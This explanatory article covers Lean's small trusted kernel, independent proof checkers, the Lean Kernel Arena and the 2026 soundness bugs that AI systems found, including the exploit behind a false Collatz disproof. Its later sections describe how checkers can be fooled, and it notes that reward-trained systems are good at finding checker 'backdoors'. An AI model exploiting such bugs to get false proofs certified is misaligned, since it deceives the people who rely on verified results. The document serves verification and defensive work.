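# Leonardo de Moura on Lean's small trusted kernel and independent proof checkers

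## Why does de Moura say that only the kernel has to be trusted?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It is also a programming language, so one file can hold both a program and a proof that it is correct. Mathematicians use Lean to formalise research, software companies use it to verify code, and AI developers use it to check whether their systems' proofs are correct.

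Leonardo de Moura created Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, before starting the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013. He now works at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that he and Sebastian Ullrich launched in August 2023 to develop Lean. In *Lean*, presented at the University of Minnesota in March 2026, de Moura (2026) told his audience that they did not need to trust him or his automation: "You only need to trust the small kernel." The kernel is the part of Lean that decides whether a finished proof is valid. According to de Moura, even if every other part of the system has bugs and the proof's author is careless or a machine, Lean will still not accept a false theorem.

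### From source text to checked proof

Someone who proves a theorem in Lean rarely writes the proof out in full. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes how Lean processes what the user writes. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and the elaborator translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language users see. The elaborator expands abbreviations, works out the arguments that the user left implicit, and runs the tactics, which are commands such as "split this goal in two" that build pieces of a proof. The result is a proof term, a complete and explicit object that the kernel accepts or rejects.

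Take the dullest possible theorem: if p holds and q holds, then "p and q" holds. A user might write

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

and the elaborator turns the three tactic lines into this proof term:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) => And.intro p q hp hq
```

The colon means "is a". `Prop` is the type of all propositions, so p is a proposition. Each proposition is also a type, whose objects are its proofs, so `hp : p` means that hp is a proof of p. An implication is a type of functions, so a proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. Logicians call this "propositions as types".

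"And" is an inductive type, defined by a list of constructors, which are the permitted ways to make an object of that type. *The Lean Theorem Prover*, an early set of slides by de Moura, Kong and colleagues (2015), gives "and" one constructor, `intro`, which takes a proof of a and a proof of b and returns a proof of "a and b". The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and successor. For every inductive type, Lean also produces a recursor, a rule for using objects of the type. Once the user states what to do for each constructor, the recursor covers every object. According to the same slides, type universes, function types and inductive types are enough for "a substantial edifice of mathematics".

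To check the term, the kernel applies one rule over and over. If f has type "for every x of type A, B", and a has type A, then f applied to a has type B with a put in place of x. Starting from the constructor, it infers:

```
And.intro             : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → a ∧ b
And.intro p           : ∀ (b : Prop), p → b → p ∧ b
And.intro p q         : p → q → p ∧ q
And.intro p q hp      : q → p ∧ q
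And.intro p q hp hq   : p ∧ q
```

With the hypotheses put back in front, the whole term has the type "for all propositions p and q, p implies that q implies p ∧ q". The kernel compares this type with the stated theorem, finds that they match, and accepts the proof.

If the last two arguments are swapped, the term becomes `And.intro p q hq hp`, and the kernel rejects it. The constructor's third argument must be a proof of p, but hq is a proof of q, and p and q are different variables. A subtler mistake is `And.intro q p hq hp`. Every step of that term is valid, but it proves q ∧ p, so it fails when the kernel finally compares its type with the theorem's statement. The kernel runs the same checks no matter who or what wrote the term.

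Two terms can match in this comparison even if they are written differently. Lean treats them as definitionally equal when they compute to the same term, and Lean's *The Type System* lists the permitted steps, which include replacing a name by its definition, applying a function to its argument and running a recursor on a constructor. In a teaching example, de Moura defines "n is odd" to mean that some k satisfies n = 2k + 1, and proves that 3 is odd by supplying k = 1. The right-hand side computes to 3, which completes the proof. With k = 2 it computes to 5, and Lean rejects the proof. The kernel plays no part in that rejection, because the tactic he uses finds that the equation is false and stops before building a term. The kernel is needed when a bad term does reach it, either because a tactic has a bug or because an author has a motive to submit one.

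A single soundness bug that let the kernel accept a proof of `False` would allow it to certify any statement. `False` is an inductive type with no constructors, so nobody can legitimately construct an object of it. But like any other inductive type, it has a recursor, which takes one case per constructor and so takes none for `False`. A proof of `False` therefore yields a proof of any statement, including 0 = 1.

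### The de Bruijn criterion

The idea of trusting a simple checker is decades older than Lean. The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived the language Automath in 1968, and Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. Automath had no automation, so the user supplied every detail and the machine verified it. In the 1970s, L.S. van Benthem Jutting used it to check an entire textbook, Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*.

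Looking back on the project in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compared an automatic prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has the easier job but must digest whatever is presented. He did not expect absolute certainty from a checker, because its result also depends on the hardware, the operating system and the compiler. He also thought it was too much to ask a checker to justify itself. If we doubt a story, he argued, the narrator's assurance that it is true should not remove the doubt, and we should look for support from "a different person".

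Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, made this a requirement. A formal proof may run to several megabytes, but the verifying program only has to check that each step follows one of a few logical rules, so a logician can read that program in the ordinary way. A system that permits "independent checking by a small program" satisfies what they call the de Bruijn criterion. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, explained that size matters because, when tools check products and further tools check those tools, the regress stops only if the last tool is simple.

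De Moura adopted the criterion from the start. His 2015 slides list "de Bruijn's Principle: small trusted kernel" among Lean's basic features and include an independent type checker in LISP as future work. His later slides, *Lean in Lean*, divide the principle into two parts, a small kernel and external checkers.

### The argument, and the contrast with Z3

De Moura restated the case for an age of AI provers in a post of March 2026, *Who Watches the Provers?* Its argument comes down to this:

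1. Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
2. Whoever finds the proof hands over a complete certificate.
3. The program that checks the certificate is small.
4. So the finder may be anything at all, including an AI that nobody can audit.

The claim that checking a proof is easier than finding one is partly a theorem. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but an algorithm can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. This needs qualifying for Lean. According to its manual, someone can craft a term on which the type checker never terminates, and definitional equality is not always transitive (a may equal b, and b equal c, without the checker accepting that a equals c). Neither defect lets a false theorem in, since a checker that runs forever has accepted nothing. The developers know of no case of non-termination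 outside code written to provoke it.

The certificate distinguishes Lean from Z3, de Moura's earlier automated prover. Z3 is an SMT solver, which takes a logical formula, mixing for instance arithmetic and arrays, and searches for values that make the formula true. Verification tools such as Dafny translate a program and its specification into such formulas and pass them to a solver. If the solver reports that no violation exists, the user ordinarily trusts the answer, but a bug in the translator or the solver can make it wrong. In *The Lean Theorem Prover*, a system description from the same year as the slides, de Moura, Kong and colleagues remark that there is typically "little more than the author's good intentions" behind the results of automated provers.

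Z3 also had a practical drawback. In a slide deck from Lean (2026), Ullrich recalls that it caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that its proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs because small edits to the code broke them. Lean was meant to be as convenient as the solver while also producing a proof term. The tactic `grind`, which de Moura wrote with Kim Morrison, uses methods from SMT solvers and produces an ordinary proof term for every fact it derives. Producing these terms may not make verification slower. Ullrich reports preliminary results in which Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, went from about three times slower than Dafny to faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

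A small kernel is more useful to a sceptic if the system also stores its proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes the main alternative to storing them, which Robin Milner devised for the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF. Its kernel also protects the logic, since only the kernel's inference rules can create an object of type "theorem". But the system discards the steps of a proof after performing them, to save memory, so a sceptic has to trust that particular kernel and has no proof to check with another program. With a stored proof, the sceptic can write the checker and has to trust only that program and the logic itself. Stored proofs are bulky, though, and Paulson notes that large ones can still exhaust a modern machine.

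The argument holds even if nobody understands how the proof was found, and this is the part that matters to de Moura now. He opened the Minnesota talk with a general-purpose AI, not specially trained for theorem proving, that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data. He also described ten AI agents that built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines, none of which he wrote. People can believe the theorems without reading those proofs, but someone still has to read the statements.

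Because only the kernel has to be trusted, its correctness matters a great deal. De Moura quotes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors", meaning ways to get a proof certified without proving anything. A system rewarded for accepted proofs has a strong incentive to find any bad term that a faulty kernel would accept. De Moura therefore calls the kernel's soundness "AI safety infrastructure".

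### How small is the kernel?

In 2015 the type checker and its supporting code came to about 6,000 lines of C++, with another 700 for inductive types. De Moura and his co-authors kept the code small by moving work out of the kernel. Users can write recursive functions and pattern matching, but the elaborator translates both into recursors before passing them to the kernel, so the kernel needs no termination checker. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, attributes the decision to keep the kernel small to periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant whose kernel had many interacting features.

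The present kernel, also in C++, does more. Its core consists of substitution, type inference, reduction and the test for definitional equality, all used in the example above. It must also check every inductive type that a user declares and generate the recursor, including for nested types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. In *Lean4Lean*, which announced his own reimplementation, Carneiro (2023) observed that even the elaborator lacks some of the tricks the kernel uses for this. The kernel also supports primitive projections, which read a field directly out of a structure, for instance the left half of a proof of p ∧ q. It has special routines for arithmetic on large numbers, because a natural number is defined as zero with "successor" applied that many times, which is impractical for a number of twenty digits.

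Barendregt and Wiedijk had already written that proof by computation puts "somewhat of a strain" on the criterion, but they considered the strain acceptable because the basic steps of computation are simple. That defence fits unfolding definitions better than fast multiplication routines. Carneiro regards most of the additions in Lean 4, the current version, as mere abbreviations, though nested inductive types are among the exceptions. He also reports that the new features brought some soundness bugs, whereas none was reported in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history.

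Lean's developers and users disagree somewhat about how to describe the kernel. In *What is the kernel, really?*, a thread begun by Murrills (2023), the developer Henrik Böving called it a very minimal implementation of the type theory, kept that way so that nothing goes wrong. Two years later, in *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) wrote that he had been telling people for years that Lean has a small core, and that they had begun to ask him for a number. Floris van Doorn, a co-author of the 2015 description, answered tentatively. He believed that nobody had designed the kernel to be as small as possible, that the line between kernel and non-kernel code was not sharp, and that the total was perhaps 20,000 lines. He thought external checkers such as nanoda and lean4lean took 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including extras like a pretty printer.

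In *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura gives a figure of under 5,000 lines for a complete checker. This does not really conflict with van Doorn's estimate, because de Moura's figure is roughly what a sceptic would have to write, while van Doorn's is for what an ordinary user of Lean runs every day. "Small" describes the sceptic's program much better. *What is the kernel?*, from an online guide to building such checkers, says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of "citizen scientists".

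Before sceptics can use their own checker, though, somebody has to export the proof from Lean in a form the checker can read. In the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the claim that only the kernel has to be trusted covers just exported proofs. If a proof stays inside Lean, the user is also trusting the elaborator, the parser and the rest of the system.

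## Which independent checkers exist, and what has been proved about them?

### How a proof leaves Lean

A program called lean4export writes a finished Lean proof to a text file that other programs can read. Breitner, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, describe the format. The file is in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Every node of every expression has its own entry, and entries refer to each other by number. In simplified form, part of the proof of "p and q" from the previous section would come out like this:

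```
7    constant   And.intro
8    variable   p
9    apply      entry 7 to entry 8
10   variable   q
11   apply      entry 9 to entry 10
```

Entry 11 stands for `And.intro p q`. The file also contains every definition the theorem uses, directly or indirectly, so a checker needs nothing else from Lean. This makes the files long. Proving that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1 takes one line in Lean, but the exported file is 572 lines long.

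Exporting matters because Lean runs the author's code while it processes a file. That code can include metaprograms, which build terms and send them directly to the kernel. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one could tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted without altering the kernel. An export file contains no code to run, and a checker reads it in a new process where the author's code has never run. An attacker can then succeed only with a term that exploits a bug in the checker.

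Producing the export still requires building the project, which runs the author's code. That code could corrupt the export file, but a sound checker will not accept a false theorem from it. At worst, the checker accepts a valid proof of a different statement, so users also have to compare the exported statement with a trusted copy. The checker's code for reading the file is also part of the trusted base (everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be believed), because a bug there could change a theorem's statement.

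### Nanoda and lean4lean

Chris Bailey's nanoda is a separate implementation of the kernel in Rust. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, about twice as fast as the official kernel. Bailey says a program with only one job can use simpler data structures. Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, suggested that the reason may just be Bailey's skill as a programmer.

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean and closely follows the C++ code of the official kernel. According to the Lean Kernel Arena page *Checker "lean4lean"*, it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original and is not really independent. In the published version of his paper, Carneiro reports that lean4lean ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib. He accepted the loss of independence because a checker written in Lean can itself be proved correct. He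 considers testing alone insufficient because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

Nanoda is therefore the better second check for programming errors in the C++ kernel, since lean4lean may have inherited them. It is less help against mistakes in the rules themselves, because a checker that takes the official kernel as its specification can copy a misconception without copying any code. In January 2026, nanoda's users noticed that it accepted declarations labelled "theorem" whose type was not a proposition. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove `False` this way, but he wanted the checkers to agree, because people writing checkers had little guidance except the official kernel's behaviour. Bailey added the missing check.

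### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena that same month. The site runs every submitted checker on a common set of export files and publishes the results. It had five checkers on 25 February 2026 and 36 by the end of November. They are written in languages including Rust, C++, Lean, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

The Lean Kernel Arena had 277 tests in late November, including 97 with invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 with valid proofs that it should accept. The tests range from 141 tutorial cases, each exercising one feature of the type theory, to complete libraries. The site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it lacks without lowering its correctness score. Crashes and timeouts count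 as declining.

The remaining 30 tests have no right answer. They record corner cases where the official kernel's behaviour may be an accident of its implementation. Judging by their names, three of them seem to cover the failure of transitivity mentioned in the previous section.

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
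| Official kernel, v4.35.0 | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| Nanoda | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 min |
| Lean4lean | 97 | 143 (7 wrongly rejected) | 40.3 min |

The site computes the times from instruction counts, so they do not show the benefit of running on several processors. Lean4lean's seven errors are all failures to accept valid proofs, which is the harmless kind of error, though two involve complete developments that a user might want to check. Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs is slightly less reliable than it looks. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site cannot tell a rejection by nanoda from most other failures, so it could count a crash on an invalid proof as a correct answer.

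Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Six of these, written in five different languages, accept the same one, which involves the recursor of a nested inductive type. Some of the six are evidently variants of each other, but not all. Checkers that share no code can therefore fail on the same input, presumably because the same rule is easy to get wrong. The 36 checkers also represent fewer than 36 separate attempts, since the official kernel appears in two versions and several other checkers appear more than once.

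### Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory

Testing a checker and comparing its results with those of other checkers make a soundness bug less likely, but ruling one out requires a proof that the rules of Lean's logic are consistent and that the checker follows them.

In earlier work on Lean 3, Carneiro gave the rules a model in set theory, which interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of that set. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so the rules cannot produce one. Lean has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are types, and the model needs a set for each universe that is big enough to hold everything that can be built inside it. The usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not guarantee such sets, so Carneiro also assumes that for every natural number n there are n inaccessible cardinals, which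 are infinite sizes large enough to supply them.

A consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" gives a system that is also consistent but proves a false statement. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for Lean than consistency. It shows that Lean's type theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts that set theory can therefore accept Lean's theorems of this kind.

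Proving that a program follows the rules has turned out to be harder. While formalising his older work, Carneiro found an error in his proof of unique typing, the claim that if a term has two types, the two are definitionally equal. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels and needed a substitution that combines levels i and j to stay within the larger of the two, but the result can only be placed at level i + j. The error doesn't invalidate the set-theoretic model, because he can construct it without unique typing. But the correctness proof for lean4lean needs some form of unique typing, for instance to justify chaining two equalities without first checking that both hold at the same type.

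The original consistency proof also does not cover two features that Lean 4 added, nested inductive types and a rule that identifies a structure with the collection of its fields. At publication, Carneiro had verified parts of lean4lean and found and fixed one soundness bug along the way. He named inductive types as the largest remaining gap in the theory. In October 2026, de Moura said he expected the verification to be finished within a few months. On 3 December, Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* a rumour that AI alone had completed the theory but Carneiro had not yet published it.

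### Con-leche and con-ron

On 30 July 2026, after AI systems had found soundness bugs in several Lean checkers, Breitner described to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a checker that would justify its steps as it ran. Whenever it simplified a term e to e′, it would also prove, in a small built-in set theory, that e and e′ stand for the same set.

This checker got through a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, partly because knowing a term's set gives less information than knowing its type. Knowing that "f applied to a" belongs to some set does not establish that f is a function or that a is in its domain, so the checker had to confirm both every time before simplifying. Breitner calls such extra work the "certification tax".

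He abandoned the program but kept a by-product, a tool that rewrites any inductive type in terms of five basic ones and proves that the rewritten version obeys the expected rules. The tool covers nested inductive types, the part of Lean's logic that worried people most. Breitner thought those worries were overblown. He considered the theory plausible and expected any bugs to be in the bookkeeping.

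On 15 October, de Moura (2026) announced con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Its proof covers every run in advance, so it avoids the overhead of verifying each run separately. Claude wrote the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, similar to Carneiro's. An environment is the full list of definitions, inductive types, axioms and theorems in a development. No such model can contain a proof of `False`, so con-leche never accepts one. This addresses both errors in the program and doubts about Lean's logic, since the model has to account for every rule that con-leche applies.

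The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts any valid proofs, however, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. The evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. In the Arena's late November results, it gave no wrong answers but declined nine tests, including one large development that the official kernel accepts.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent and that the official kernel was right to accept the proof. Some assumption like the first is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The second matters because con-leche was written in response to doubts about the official kernel, but other programs can also check the proof, since it is an ordinary Lean development. The Arena uses an export of con-leche as one of its tests, and nanoda and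 lean4lean both accept it, so an error in the proof would have to get past both of them as well as the official kernel.

A remaining weakness is that the theorem describes con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the program Lean's compiler produces from it. If the library that multiplies large numbers returned a wrong product for certain inputs, con-leche could accept a false equation even though its algorithm is correct.

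Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made using AI, guards against this by relying on Rust's compiler and libraries instead of Lean's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both toolchains would contain the same bug, so if one kernel accepts a false proof, the other should reject it. Breitner also proved that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, so in effect it accepts only what that algorithm permits. He used Aeneas for the proof, a tool that translates Rust programs into the languages of several proof assistants, according to Lean's website.

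The pair gives no such protection against errors they share, such as a flaw in the theorem's formal statement. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Mathlib with 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and takes about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November, con-leche's processor time in the Arena was 17.0 minutes, half the official kernel's, and con-ron's was 9.55 minutes.

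### Running the checkers, and the problem of size

Until recently, users had to fetch and run an external checker by hand. Lean v4.35.0 added the `lake check` command, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox using the official kernel without the rest of Lean. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary build might continue and give a wrong answer.

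The official kernel is changing too. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write and the specification easier to validate, a project the kernel's developers call the kernel renovation. Breitner reviews each change, makes the same change in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change broke consistency, that repair should be impossible.

De Moura's main worry about external checking is scale. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. Some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current approach will not work for developments of this size. The text export format is bulky, and external checkers recheck everything each time, even if the author has changed only one lemma. The Lean FRO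 is working on binary export formats and incremental checking.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The checkers faced a large test five weeks after the announcement, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published a four-page note and the Lean code instead of a paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to referee by reading, so acceptance of the proof depended on the checkers.

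Sutherland (2026) logged the first day's checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The export came to 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times the size of Mathlib's. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, but it read Lean's compiled files instead of the export, and five modules passed only after Sutherland raised its step limit. By then, the official kernel had also replayed every compiled module. Its run on the export, which can use only one thread, was still going that night.

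The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean both declined the proof because neither supported one of its inductive types. Sutherland built a newer version of con-leche from source, and that version accepted the proof. Because the two kernels share an algorithm, they also share its gaps. Without the newer version, neither verified kernel could have accepted or rejected the proof that day.

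Claude had helped find the proof, had written con-leche, and was running Sutherland's checks through the coding tool Claude Code. By de Moura's argument, this should not matter as long as someone else can repeat the checks with other programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. By then the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the export, and the two communities certified the proof as correct.

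## What happened when AI systems looked for bugs in the kernels?

In March 2026, de Moura wrote in *Who Watches the Provers?* that soundness bugs in Lean's kernel had appeared only in extension layers, the features added around the core logic. He added that the developers had fixed each bug within a day and that at least one independent kernel had caught each bug. By the end of August, AI systems and people working with them had found enough new bugs to test these claims.

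### The record up to March

De Moura's example was a 2022 bug in the kernel's arithmetic on large numbers, which let through a false proof that nanoda rejected, though probably only later. In September 2023, after de Moura mentioned several independent kernels in a talk, Shanabrook asked in *Implementing independent kernel* (2023) whether any of them worked with Lean 4. Ullrich replied that he knew of none, though he believed nanoda had "some partial support". The example therefore shows that a checker completed afterwards did not share the mistake, but it is poor evidence that an independent kernel was protecting anyone in 2022.

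A similar bug from January 2021 has a fuller public record. In *Contradiction?*, Himmel (2021) posted a proof of `False` that a development build of Lean 4 accepted. Lean defines the remainder of n on division by zero as n, so 1 mod 0 is 1, but the C routine that the kernel used for speed returned 0. Combining a library theorem that 1 mod 0 = 1 with the kernel's result that 1 mod 0 = 0 gave 1 = 0. Carneiro located the faulty line in seven minutes, and de Moura pushed a fix the same day. Consistent with de Moura's record, the bug was in an extension layer and the fix was quick, but a user found the contradiction, not an independent kernel.

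Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search proof checkers for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. The result seemed to favour Lean, but a failed search is weak evidence that a kernel is correct. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) classes the correctness of a kernel as a $\Pi_1$ statement, which is a claim about every possible input. No number of failed attacks can prove such a claim, although one bad input would refute it.

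The two nanoda bugs also mattered, even for someone who runs the official kernel as well. The official kernel would reject a false proof that only nanoda accepts, but an attacker who can fool nanoda has half of what is needed to get past both.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the official kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When the kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the function's argument with a free variable, which stands for an object assumed to exist. A finished declaration must not contain a free variable of this kind, because it would then rest on an unjustified assumption. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents it hides from later proofs.

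The release notes for the fix, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026), describe the danger as limited. An attacker needed to run a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, a tool that exports an untrusted proof and checks it against a trusted copy of the statement.

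Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a repository that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. It showed none of the usual warning signs. Openwall (2026), a site that carries security advisories, noted that the exploit added no axioms, left no gaps in the proof and worked with kernel checking at its strictest setting.

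The bug involved nested inductive types. The following harmless declarations show where it was:

```
inductive Box (n : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | put : α → Box n α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box 3 Tree → Tree
```

A `Box n α` holds one object of type α. The number n is a phantom parameter, meaning it is part of the type but nothing stored in the box refers to it. `Tree` is nested because a tree can contain a box that contains another tree. To handle this, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, in effect a special box for trees, whose constructor takes a tree. The auxiliary type leaves out the 3, and the kernel checked only that type, so it never checked the 3.

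That does no harm here, because 3 really is a number. But a metaprogram could put an ill-typed term in the same position. De Moura (2026) confirms in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an attacker could use such a term to prove `False`. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the term, so the attacker had to send the declaration directly to the kernel. Exporting the proof did not help, since the export file included the bad declaration.

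Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection names the type of structure whose field it reads, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof placed an expression that exploited this bug in the argument the official kernel skipped, and nanoda accepted it. Lean4lean had inherited the official kernel's bug along with its design.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Only users with an out-of-date nanoda were exposed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner guesses that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

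On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. They had again fixed a bug within a day of the report, although the false proof had been public for three days.

De Moura describes the error as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. He adds that Carneiro would have found it when verifying that part of lean4lean. According to Openwall, he commented that this would keep happening because AI systems are good at exploiting kernel soundness bugs.

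### The bug hunt in August

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It turned up more programming mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The next release notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026), list twelve changes to the kernel. Six of these fix actual or possible soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's:

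| What the kernel got wrong | Found by | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed free variables in opaque declarations | Hulin | No |
| Skipped arguments to phantom parameters | Kumar | Yes |
| Checked too little for free variables elsewhere (possible bug) | Selsam | No |
| Mishandled part of the module system | Selsam | No |
| Failed to recognise some types as propositions | Selsam | Yes |
| Confused users' names with its own names for nested types | Selsam | No |

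The last column matters most to someone checking a stranger's proof. The two bugs that survive export could lead even a careful user to accept an invalid proof after exporting it and rechecking it with only the official kernel.

Two further soundness bugs count more against de Moura's record. The developers fixed both in a patch release on 21 August, and the release notes, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026), describe them.

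Selsam found one of the bugs with OpenAI's internal models. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found to be definitionally equal. If it had matched a with b, and b with c, all three went into one group, and it then treated a and c as equal. But Lean's equality test is not transitive, so the kernel might have found a and c unequal if it had compared them without using the groups. Its result therefore depended on which comparisons it had made earlier.

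The extra yes was correct in itself, since the test can miss equalities but never reports false ones. But the inconsistency allowed a crafted input to make the kernel generate a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule, and this mismatch could be used to derive `False`. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and Nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, and it re-checks every recursor it generates.

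The other bug undermined a safeguard that Lean needs because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose one proof of "some number exists" contains 0 and another contains 1. If a user could read the number back out, the two equal proofs would give 0 = 1. So before the kernel lets anyone read a field out of an object, it checks whether the object is a proof. The faulty test simplified a type and checked whether the result was literally `Prop`. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel concluded that the object was not a proof and skipped the safeguard. The corrected kernel raises an error instead. The developers had to make the correction twice because another file contained its own copy of the faulty test.

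Nanoda accepted this false proof too. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug, so de Moura's claim that some independent kernel catches every error may still hold, though barely. His claim about extension layers does not hold, because the grouping bug was in the test for definitional equality, which is part of the kernel's core.

According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, OpenAI reported three soundness issues after adversarial testing by AI, all fixed by Lean 4.34.0. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the whole bug hunt. By October, he was writing that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including the kernel.

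### How much does a second kernel help?

The Collatz case showed that one proof can exploit a different bug in each checker. This contradicted de Moura's argument in March that an attacker would need to exploit the same bug in every kernel.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that faulty tactics sometimes produce bad proofs by accident, and that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, independently of the other. Then one bad proof in a million gets past both. Now suppose that an attacker can generate a million bad proofs with those same odds and try them at home. The chance that at least one gets past both kernels is

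1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Even this assumes an attacker who guesses blindly. An attacker who knows a bug in each kernel, and can exploit both in one proof, succeeds every time, so the risk depends on whether such a pair of bugs exists. Suppose each kernel independently has a 10% chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find, and half of all such pairs can be combined. The attacker then has a 10% chance of fooling one kernel and a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance of fooling both. The second kernel cuts the risk by a factor of 20, not 1,000. If there is also a 2% chance that both kernels contain the same mistake, as the official kernel and nanoda did in August, the total rises to about 2.5%.

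It is realistic to assume that only some pairs of bugs can be combined, because a term that exploits a bug in one kernel is usually rejected by the other. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine because it left a place that the official kernel did not inspect at all, where an attacker could put whatever nanoda would accept. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026), attribute the combined exploit to "the nature of this bug".

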